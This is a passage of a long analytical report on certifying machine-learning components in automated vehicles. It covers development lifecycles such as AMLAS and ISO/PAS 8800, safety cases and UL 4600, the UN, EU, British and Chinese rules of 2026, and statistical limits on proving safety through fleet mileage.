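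SMIRK shows that a team can follow a written lifecycle for machine learning from start to finish. The process exposed a failed requirement and led to a remedy. Because the team published its records, an outsider can find the construction worker in them. But the team still found the results acceptable and approved them, and following AMLAS did not prevent that.

### Standards and drafts beyond York

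Regulators and standards bodies have written, or are still writing, their own lifecycles.

| Document | Field | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Autonomous systems in general | University guidance, 2021; later version described in 2025 |
| EASA learning assurance | Aviation | Regulator's guidance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published specification, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety in general | Published technical report, 2024 |
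| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety in general | In preparation when last listed, in May 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aviation | Draft |
| Extended V-model (Ullrich and colleagues) | Complex systems with AI, including vehicles | Research proposal, 2025 |

None of these documents has the force of law by itself. The European Commission's regulation on automated driving dates from 2022, before ISO published either of its documents.

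The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends the V-shaped lifecycle into a W. In the first half, the team sets requirements for the data and the training, trains a model and verifies it. In the second half, the team converts that model into the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, this time also against the original requirements. The second half is needed because the two versions can behave differently, as in York's example of the lighter software library.

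For cars, the closest match to the missing lifecycle is ISO/PAS 8800. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a fault. It adds safety requirements for AI components, a lifecycle for datasets, an assurance argument and measures after deployment. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster and with less consensus than an international standard. A carmaker can follow it today, but ISO may still revise it substantially or withdraw it.

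ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers functional safety across industries, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, and they can be enough for the second when combined with additional methods. Nobody has identified adequate methods for the third. The certification company Nemko notes that a technical report contains only guidance, so nobody can certify a product against it alone.

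Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain actual requirements. DIN, the German standards body, says in its project notice *Artificial intelligence* that they will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that engineers use as a development tool. A further part will give examples of application.

The draft aviation standard ARP6983/ED-324 comes from a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The committee began work in 2019, and its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a process for a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. Conventional standards continue to apply to the rest of the system.

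The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than DAL C, the middle of aviation's five levels, so developers cannot use it for functions that the hazard analysis places at a higher level. This caution is reasonable for a first issue, but it excludes the functions whose failure would do the most harm. If cars used aviation's scale, those functions would plausibly include braking for pedestrians in a driverless car.

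The schedule has also slipped. The first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. As of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting information and worked use cases should follow in mid-2027. Even after publication, aviation authorities would have to recognise the document before makers could rely on it for approval.

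Ullrich and colleagues proposed their extension of the V-model in 2025. The team works in repeated cycles rather than a single pass down and up the V, using real and synthetic data and applying what it learns from each cycle to the next. This suits pedestrian detectors, which will need frequent updates, but because the extension is a research proposal, assessors cannot use it as an official standard.

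The documents resemble one another, which supports the view that engineers are converging on a lifecycle. The committees may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently, because the documents' writers have drawn on each other's work. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, which presents the lifecycle at the core of the aviation draft, compares it with EASA's guidance, AMLAS and the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. Paterson and colleagues also say that AMLAS supported the work on ISO/PAS 8800.

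### Enough data, enough testing and what to repeat

An assessor using one of these documents would still have to decide how much data is enough. AMLAS does not set an amount. In the stop-sign example, the team must collect images for every viable combination of weather, light and other conditions. The ranges allow up to 1,728 combinations, and the requirement does not specify how many images each one needs.

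To be more exact, Borg and colleagues removed the word "sufficient" from the data requirements they adapted from earlier work, and required the data to include "all types" of pedestrian in the ODD. They could do this because the simulator's catalogue contained only eight types, but no such catalogue exists for Hamburg. The size of a dataset can also be misleading, since the 202,712 pedestrian images in SMIRK's verification set show only three people.

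The aviation committee sets objectives for data that vary with the safety effect of the function, much as integrity levels do. But this only ranks functions by the rigour they need. Someone still has to work out how many examples of people in dark coats at dusk the data must include at a given level.

Testers usually replace code coverage with coverage of the operating conditions. They divide the conditions into groups and show that they have tested each group, or each pair of groups. SMIRK's testers had 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle, starting point and appearance, and chose 25 scenarios that together contained every pair of values. This is an established way to test software, and an assessor learns much more from it than from running every line of a network's code.

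The method depends on the kind of grouping that Delseny and colleagues considered unsolved for neural networks, and SMIRK's results show how such grouping can go wrong. One group contained all distances above 50 metres. With the cage on, the detector found the child in 99.4% of images up to 80 metres, but in only 76% of those beyond. This did no harm there because SMIRK did not have to cover the longer distances. On a real road, a tester would have to know where detection drops before setting the boundary between groups, but would need the test results to find out.

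Mathematical proof could cover some of the cases that test images miss, by showing that small changes to an image cannot change the model's answer. But such a proof gives little assurance that the model will recognise a pedestrian in a coat that appears in none of the images.

A written lifecycle helps most with updates, because it specifies which records to reopen. Suppose the Hamburg service again reports missed pedestrians in hooded coats. Under AMLAS, the team would add such coats to the data requirements, collect new images, retrain, verify the new model and go through the deployment stage again. If the reports revealed a new kind of hazard, the team would have to return to scoping. For example, problems during deployment of a diagnostic system for prostate cancer led its developers to revise their original hazard analysis.

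AMLAS does not specify which old test results remain valid after retraining, so the cautious course is still to repeat every test. The verification images may also need replacing, because they can no longer serve as an independent test once the team has used failures on them to decide what to fix. A service that retrains every month would need a steady supply of new ones.

The aviation draft avoids part of the problem by banning learning in service. Once deployed, a model counts as software and is either qualified or not. A retrained model would presumably have to qualify again, which is a clear rule but a potentially slow process. The extended V-model makes repetition a normal part of development, but the maker still has to justify any test it skips.

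### The shortage of pass marks

Critics can accept every stage of these lifecycles and still object that the documents describe what a team should argue but not when an assessor should accept the argument. Paterson and colleagues concede much of this, listing as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid in service.

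Borg and colleagues had to fill this gap when they developed SMIRK. They took its main target, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked in simulation that the figure worked for their system, but York's researchers had published it as an illustration, not as a pass mark.

Defenders reply that a general standard cannot contain such numbers. The number of stop signs a detector may miss depends on the car's speed, brakes and other sensors, and on whether a person can take over. Paterson and colleagues insist that a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system in a particular environment. ISO 26262 doesn't specify how many pedestrians a detector may miss either, and assessors have worked with it for years.

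This reply is right about performance targets, which depend on the vehicle. If regulators set an acceptable risk for the vehicle, a team can in principle derive its detector's target from that, as in the scoping stage. The reply is less convincing about how much evidence is needed. With ordinary software, an assessor can reject a test campaign for falling short of the required code coverage, without arguing about the product. There is not yet an agreed equivalent for images.

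The aviation committee has come closest to writing a lifecycle for machine learning, with objectives that depend on criticality. But in its presentation, the committee equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which makes the choice of threshold decisive. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, still refers to uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although the work behind it ended in September 2024.

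A lifecycle without pass marks is still useful to an assessor, who can ask for the log, check that nobody trained on the verification images, and see who chose each threshold and why. But two assessors could examine the same file and reach different decisions, which an accepted lifecycle is supposed to prevent.

### End-to-end and foundation models

These lifecycles suit a component with one narrow job, such as finding stop signs. Some developers now use end-to-end models, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Others adapt foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, to their own purposes.

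AMLAS focuses on supervised learning before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues exclude generative models, such as large language models, in a footnote. An end-to-end model that learns offline from recordings of human drivers arguably counts as supervised learning. But scoping depends on the team being able to give the component a narrower requirement than the vehicle has. If the network does all the driving, its requirement is to drive safely, and there may be no separate stop-sign detector to test. The team would have to judge the network mainly by the car's behaviour.

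Foundation models first cause difficulty at the data management stage, where the team must show that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A carmaker that buys a model may never see its training data. Borg and colleagues avoided this problem by training their network from scratch. In the York example, the team starts from a network built for an autonomous truck and justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes. A network trained on pictures from across the internet would need a different justification, and AMLAS does not supply one.

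The aviation draft leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to its second issue. The ISO documents have a wider scope. According to BSI, the British standards body, the proposal for TS 22440 applies to all types of AI technology unless otherwise stated, but gives specific details only for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles generally. The maker of an end-to-end car could therefore claim that either document covers the car, but would have to work out most of the method itself.

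## The view that a safety case can replace an agreed lifecycle

Some engineers and regulators think each maker should be free to work out its own development method, whether for a single detector or an end-to-end driving system, as long as its safety case convinces the regulator. On this view, makers don't have to wait for the industry to agree on a lifecycle for machine learning, though they can cite one as evidence if it is agreed later.

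In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators write a safety case for each platform, and Britain made this a legal duty in 1992. Platforms differ, and an operator knows its own platform better than an inspector working from a common rulebook does.

The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes something similar for one class of automated vehicle. The maker would submit evidence of what the vehicle is and how it will operate, along with its safety analysis, test results and safety management system. It would also have to submit a "safety argument" explaining why all this evidence together is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. According to HORIBA MIRA, this allows alternative ways of assuring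 safety while giving the regulator a full record to examine.

AMLAS also produces a safety case, but it prescribes the stages for producing it. Under HORIBA MIRA's proposal, a manufacturer could follow AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 or its own method.

### A small safety case for the Hamburg car

As in AMLAS, a safety case supports a main claim with narrower claims, and supports those with evidence such as test reports. Each claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians", and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, guidance from the University of York, provides ready-made patterns for these trees.

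For the driverless service in Hamburg, the main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its ODD, which is urban roads at up to 60 km/h without snow. The team supports it with four narrower claims:

1. The car detects a pedestrian early enough to stop. At 60 km/h, this means at least 1.64 seconds before a collision. The evidence is a set of test results for the camera and for the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.
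2. The car brakes once it has detected someone. The evidence is a code review and track tests with a dummy.
3. The car rarely brakes for nothing. The evidence is a count of false alarms on recorded drives.
4. The car notices when it is leaving its ODD, and stops. The evidence is a series of tests at the limits, for example in the first snow.

An assessor should first check whether these four claims are enough. They aren't, because the car could detect a child on the pavement, predict that the child will stay there, and brake too late when the child runs after a ball. The team needs a fifth claim, about prediction. No test report would have revealed the omission, because every report covers a claim the team had already thought of.

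The first claim also needs checking. Suppose that in tests with 100,000 pedestrians, the camera and the lidar each miss 100, or one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same person only once in a million encounters. With this figure in the team's safety case, the claim looks well supported.

A counter-argument, or defeater, is a reason to doubt a claim despite the evidence for it. On a wet evening, for example, a dark, soaked coat reflects little light to the camera and little of the laser pulse to the lidar, so the two sensors may miss the same people. The team has to address this in the safety case, so it counts these cases in its records. If the lidar also missed 20 of the 100 people the camera missed, the car missed 20 people in 100,000, or one in 5,000. Both test reports were correct, but this is 200 times the rate in the safety case.

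The team could add a thermal camera or exclude wet evenings from the ODD. It could also limit the car to 30 km/h on such evenings, which under the European formula shortens the distance at which braking must begin from about 27 metres to 8. Each remedy needs new evidence. The thermal camera may have difficulty detecting someone in a well-insulated coat, and people may step out from between parked cars less than 8 metres ahead.

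### UL 4600 and Waymo's published approach

UL 4600 is the best-known standard for safety cases of this kind. The American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including its learned components, its maintenance and the people around it. It does not prescribe a lifecycle, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

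UL 4600 specifies the topics a safety case must cover and gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes under each. The maker must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An assessor can therefore use the lists to find and object to omissions, such as a missing claim about prediction. The assessor must be independent of the development team but may work for the same company.

The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds once the product is in service. In Hamburg, the maker could count how often the lidar detects someone the camera missed. If the safety case assumes one in 1,000 and the cars record one in 200, the claim about the camera is wrong, and the maker can find this out before anyone is hurt.

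The European Commission has tested such indicators on SHRP2, a dataset of ordinary American driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means a random crash gets a higher risk score than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results, but they come from human drivers, and ranking recorded crashes is easier than predicting how many crashes a fleet will have.

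Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The main claim of its safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts hazards by whether they come from the system's architecture (such as a failed sensor), the car's behaviour in traffic or the running of the service. It then assesses the case's credibility by checking the argument from the main claim down and the trustworthiness of the evidence from the bottom up. Waymo continues to revise the case after deployment as data come in.

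Waymo published its approach but not the full safety case or the evidence behind it. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash statistics, but not whether the company counted joint misses on wet evenings. SMIRK, the Swedish braking system, is a much less impressive product, but its safety case is far easier to examine because the team published everything.

### The two UN instruments of June 2026

The two instruments the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 put the safety case at the centre of international vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting the regulation into national law, in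 whole or in part. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In June, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

Much of the detailed commentary describes the draft of early 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the drafters' final corrections mostly changed numbering, brackets and cross-references, though some changed fallback and data recording.

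The general standard is that the system must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' association. The more specific requirements are not numerical. According to Sidley, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events. When a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The draft sets no detection rate for pedestrians and nothing comparable to the European braking formula.

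Under these rules, the maker of the Hamburg car would start with its safety management system, which has to cover development, production, deployment and the period afterwards. The system needs regular internal and independent audits. The maker also has to describe the ODD in detail, including road types, speed limits, other road users, and weather and lighting conditions such as those on wet November evenings.

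The safety case then has to show that the maker has identified and reduced the hazards and tested the car enough for the conditions in the ODD. The maker can count simulation alongside track and road tests only if it can show that the simulation is credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the requirements for showing credibility extend to the qualifications of individual staff.

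According to Sidley, the authority may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests to check the maker's results. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes how an assessor may choose scenarios for confirmatory tests based on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The scenarios can lie inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor who doubted the claim about independent sensors could therefore run a test with the dummy in a wet coat.

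After approval, the maker has to monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The vehicles also have to record safety-related data in a standard format. Reportable events include injuries that need medical attention. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this criterion too broad because it could cover someone who asks a pharmacy for a bandage.

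The Japanese co-chair fairly described the drafts as relying more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The drafts still include tests, but for most of them the maker proposes the pass mark and the authority decides whether the safety case justifies it.

The draft guidance gives assessors some help in deciding how much testing is enough. They can consider which operating environments, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules the tests covered, though according to a footnote none of these is sufficient alone. An earlier version discussed statistical methods for choosing the sample size for tests of how the system falls back to a safe state. The revised text drops these methods and encourages makers to explain the number of scenarios they chose, but it still encourages them to show their calculations for tests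 with human participants.

### Learned components under the UN rules

According to Sidley, the UN rules do not mandate any specific technology, so a learned pedestrian detector must meet the same requirements as a hand-written one. The maker must show that the car detects pedestrians but does not have to follow a particular procedure for collecting images or training the network.

The drafters are now considering whether this is enough. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the group identify the issues raised by end-to-end systems, discuss possible requirements specific to them, and then amend the rules. The proposal suggests that the adopted text does not already deal with such systems. Japan's paper, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, lists three concerns: limited insight into the system's decisions, difficulty reproducing its behaviour, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident.

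The last of these could cause trouble even under the present rules. A proposed clarification would require a root cause analysis after any collision involving the system during the maker's road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the maker would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. A team working on the pedestrian detector might trace a collision to a shortage of hooded coats in the training images. The maker of an end-to-end car may be able to show only that the collision no longer happens after retraining, and an assessor would have to decide whether that counts as dealing with the cause.

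A separate UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles and plans to submit it in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. So the rules for approving these cars may take effect several months before regulators agree on a common description of the AI in them.

### European, British and Chinese rules

| Rules | What they prescribe | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Audited safety management, a safety case, three kinds of testing, monitoring in service | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
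| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Maker's safety documentation and audit, with numerical requirements and tests | In force; numbers limited except for valet parking |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | A test of whether the vehicle drives safely and legally, judged against published principles | Passed in 2024; principles in draft |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Provisions based on the UN draft, with more detail | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 |

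The EU's 2022 regulation is more prescriptive than the UN rules because it sets numerical requirements. It also requires the manufacturer to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which the European Commission defines as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. This is easier to meet than the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver, because manual driving includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. A car slightly safer than the average manually driven one could meet the European definition but not the UN standard.

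The European rules also apply only to vehicles in a predefined area or on a predefined route between two hubs, and to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The EU has restricted approvals of complete vehicles to small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission planned to adopt rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024. It adopted them for valet parking in March 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) describes this as a shift from pilot projects towards large-series production.

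The Commission required more than makers' documents before lifting the limit. In the recitals of the draft, published on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, it considers extra technical requirements and validation in selected scenarios necessary before approving unlimited numbers. It also stresses that these cars move at very low speed in parking areas. The Commission therefore prescribed more tests and allowed large numbers first where a mistake does the least harm, so the change would not help a taxi service in Hamburg.

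Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test", meaning it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road. According to Mondaq, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or the software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The government will judge vehicles against a statement of safety principles, and it consulted on a draft between 17 June and 9 September 2026.

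The National Law Review lists the draft's ten principles, which concern behaviour on the road. The vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, respond to the emergency services and stay within its design limits. None of the principles covers how the maker develops the software. Any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which makes the benchmark stricter than the EU's.

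The British law also addresses a weakness of any system that relies on the maker's own evidence. Companies commit an offence if they give false or misleading information about the safety of their vehicles, or destroy information to keep it from the authorities. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. Many of the Act's provisions were not yet in force in early 2026, so nobody knows how well this will work.

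China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers vehicles that drive themselves, whether or not they rely on a person to take over when asked. It applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January, China's representative told the drafting group's parent body that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions (record reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs). China and the EU have thus both kept more detailed rules than the safety-case approach strictly needs.

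### Bias in a case that the maker writes

People who write a safety case want to conclude that the car is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is and stop when they have enough. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. The Hamburg team multiplied two small probabilities and got a very favourable number, but it would probably have checked its arithmetic if the result had been one in 5,000.

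This has happened with much simpler technology. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the work had missed important dangers, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open, but QinetiQ, the independent adviser, still signed off the work.

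Advocates reply that good practice has improved. They now expect a safety case to list counter-arguments and answer them, and UL 4600's lists of common mistakes make it harder to overlook a topic. Waymo's separate credibility check serves a similar purpose. These measures help when someone is looking for problems, but an assessor who wants to finish quickly can accept a weak answer to a counter-argument as easily as a weak claim. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and it still failed.

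A prescribed lifecycle does not remove the bias either. The SMIRK team followed AMLAS and still approved a detector that often missed the construction worker. With a safety case, a sceptic who is allowed to read it can at least challenge a specific claim.

### Assessors without agreed criteria

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports adopting the global regulation but objects to much of its content. It points out that nobody has defined a competent and careful driver in measurable terms, or how much validation is "sufficient". It argues that rules about process depend on the judgement of whoever applies them, and that third-party review doesn't solve this. It also doubts whether outside reviewers have the technical capacity to assess automated driving in complex traffic.

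Its members would pay for the audits and prefer to certify their own vehicles, so they have an interest in saying this. But a maker also has a legitimate interest in knowing what it must achieve before it spends several years developing a car. AAMVA (2026), the association of American vehicle administrators, sees the draft more favourably and supports its emphasis on performance over prescriptive requirements.

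The Alliance would like objective performance measures based on scenarios. Specialists who met at Schloss Dagstuhl in April 2024 found that these hardly exist yet for learned components (*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, edited by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues). They call a safety metric for machine learning a contradiction, because safety belongs to the whole system and a component can only have performance metrics. Like SafeTRANS, they see no systematic way yet to link those metrics to the safety of the vehicle. If this is right, regulators could not have written the pass marks that the Alliance wants, and they relied on a safety case partly because they had no alternative.

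Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the structure and use of safety cases are not standardised either. Some researchers treat a safety case as a model that a computer can evaluate, and others as a document that people read to understand the risk. If the Hamburg maker retrains its detector every month, a model would let software find the claims that depend on the old test results, but only where someone had recorded the link. The original Hamburg safety case recorded no link between the lidar and wet coats.

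UN officials are trying to reduce the differences between assessors. A guidance document for the November 2026 session explains how to structure a safety case and show that a requirement is met. A series of workshops on applying the rules began on 15 October. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, describes the regulations as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

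Until assessors reach similar judgements, mutual recognition makes the differences between them more serious. If one authority accepts the Hamburg car's figure of one in a million and another would have counted the joint misses, the maker can apply to the first. The other countries that apply Regulation 185 would then generally have to recognise the approval. The drafters have listed the mutual recognition provisions for review.

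### Uncertainty on the public road

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises EU regulation on different grounds. He argues that nobody can fully inspect or verify an automated vehicle's behaviour in a laboratory, and that European regulators have responded by restricting where the vehicle drives, judging its overall behaviour in scenarios without examining how its components work, and relying more on road testing and on surveillance after sale. In his account, the boundary between testing and deployment disappears, approval never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects of an experiment that continues after the vehicle reaches the market.

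If a maker puts 1,500 cars on the road and each drives ten hours a day, together they drive about 5.5 million hours a year. At the Commission's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would cause roughly one death every two years. If the safety case understates the risk by a factor of ten, they would cause five or six deaths in the first year, and those deaths might be the first clear evidence of the mistake.

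Defenders can answer that every approval leaves some uncertainty. Regulators also monitor medicines after approval, and carmakers recall conventional cars with faulty brakes. The restrictions on how many cars are deployed and where they drive limit the harm while the evidence accumulates, and indicators such as near-misses should reveal an unsafe car before several people have died. If the cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road would also mean that more people are hurt.

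The reply justifies monitoring but not a weak approval. Unlike patients in a drug trial, a pedestrian crossing a street in Hamburg has not agreed to take part. Monitoring also works only if the maker chose the right indicators. If the indicator is sudden braking, a car that fails to detect people on wet evenings will still score well, because it does not brake for them.

### What the assessor still has to decide

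The safety case removes the legal need for an accepted lifecycle. Under the UN rules, an authority that finds the evidence convincing can approve a car whose maker invented its own development method.

Even with a safety case, the assessor still needs much of what an agreed lifecycle provides. To believe that the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the assessor needs trustworthy records of data, training and testing. If the maker followed a known lifecycle, the assessor can check whether it did so properly. Otherwise, the assessor has to judge the maker's own method first, and then do the same for the next maker, whose method will be different.

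The UN drafters seem to have recognised this, since they combined the safety case with audits of the management system and detailed requirements for simulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that these audits and requirements regulate manufacturers' internal processes. They do, but an assessor who had only the finished argument would have little basis for trusting the numbers in it.

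Unlike a lifecycle, a safety case also lets authorities approve some vehicles before engineers agree on a development method. This avoids a circular problem, since engineers can prove a method only in products already in service. For this to help, authorities need to compare safety cases from different makers and publish what they learn. However, Troubitsyna and colleagues observe that makers treat their training data as a competitive advantage. Makers may therefore not want rivals to read details of what the data contains.

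## Whether driving on the road can prove safety

Some people would approve a car once its fleet has driven far enough and hurt few enough people, regardless of its development lifecycle or safety case. Critics have argued since the early 1990s that nobody can test for long enough to show this. Their argument was easy to accept in 2016, when Google was testing 55 self-driving cars. But by the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, as Google's project is now called, had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so it is worth recalculating whether a fleet can drive far enough.

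### Miles without a death

Suppose that every mile carries the same small chance λ of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−λn). If nobody has died after n miles, λ is probably not large, because a larger λ would probably have led to a death by then. Statisticians usually use the 95% upper confidence limit, which is the λ that would give n miles without a death only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

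In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher death rate, a maker would need to drive them 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. If one death occurred, the numerator would rise from 2.996 to 4.74 and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The European Commission's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is stricter. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars meet the limit, a maker would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. The small series of 1,500 cars described earlier, each driving ten hours a day, would take five and a half years to reach that total. But under European law the maker needs approval before it can put those cars on the road.

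### Two results from 1993

Two papers on software for aircraft and other critical systems made this argument long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing such a rate takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running at once.

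They also rejected the obvious shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs, but such models have no record of being accurate at failure rates this low. Another is to run several independently written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. But the programs may fail on the same inputs, and showing that they don't would take about as much testing as the team was trying to avoid. The Hamburg team made this mistake of assuming independence with its camera and lidar.

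Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of 1,000 more is one in two, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. To believe in a very low failure rate, the assessor needs either a test about as long as the failure-free period being claimed or strong grounds for confidence before the test starts.

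Cars have an easier safety target than aircraft. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, roughly 270 times the rate that Butler and Finelli considered. A large commercial fleet can drive enough miles to test for that rate, but a fleet of prototypes can't.

### Kalra and Paddock's estimates

The best-known calculation for cars comes from *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016) posed three statistical questions for each of three benchmarks for human drivers, measured in events per 100 million miles.

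| Miles needed to show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

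Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles of driving.

The distance in the last row is λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))², where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the car's. The 1.645 limits the chance that a car no better than a human driver passes to 5%. The 0.842 gives a car that is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. Leaving out the 0.842 would reduce the distance to 5 billion miles, but a car that is 20% better would then fail half the time. With both numbers included, a car that is only 5% better would need 215 billion miles.

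Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. About 99 people would die during the longer test, compared with 124 if human drivers covered the same distance. They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these methods, and recommended rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

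They called even these figures optimistic because they had treated the human fatality rate as exactly known and constant. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because of better vehicle design. A maker that spends ten years proving that its car matches the human rate may find that the rate has fallen in the meantime.

However, the 11 billion miles figure applies to a car that is only 20% safer than a human driver. If the car's true death rate were 80% lower than that of human drivers, a fleet could show that it was safer by driving 580 million miles with at most two deaths, and it would have an 87% chance of doing so. Whether road driving can prove anything about deaths therefore depends heavily on how safe the car is, which nobody knows beforehand.

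### Constant software, constant conditions and independent miles

All these calculations treat every mile as equivalent, but makers update the software, so early and late miles come from somewhat different products.

A fleet's overall death rate also averages over different driving conditions. Suppose that wet, dark evenings account for 2% of a fleet's 275 million miles and that nobody has died. The upper limit on the death rate for the whole record matches the human rate. But the fleet has driven only 5.5 million miles on wet, dark evenings, and the upper limit for those miles is about 55 deaths per 100 million, fifty times the human average. This may not matter while the mix of conditions stays the same, but the fleet's average no longer applies if the maker moves the cars to Hamburg in November.

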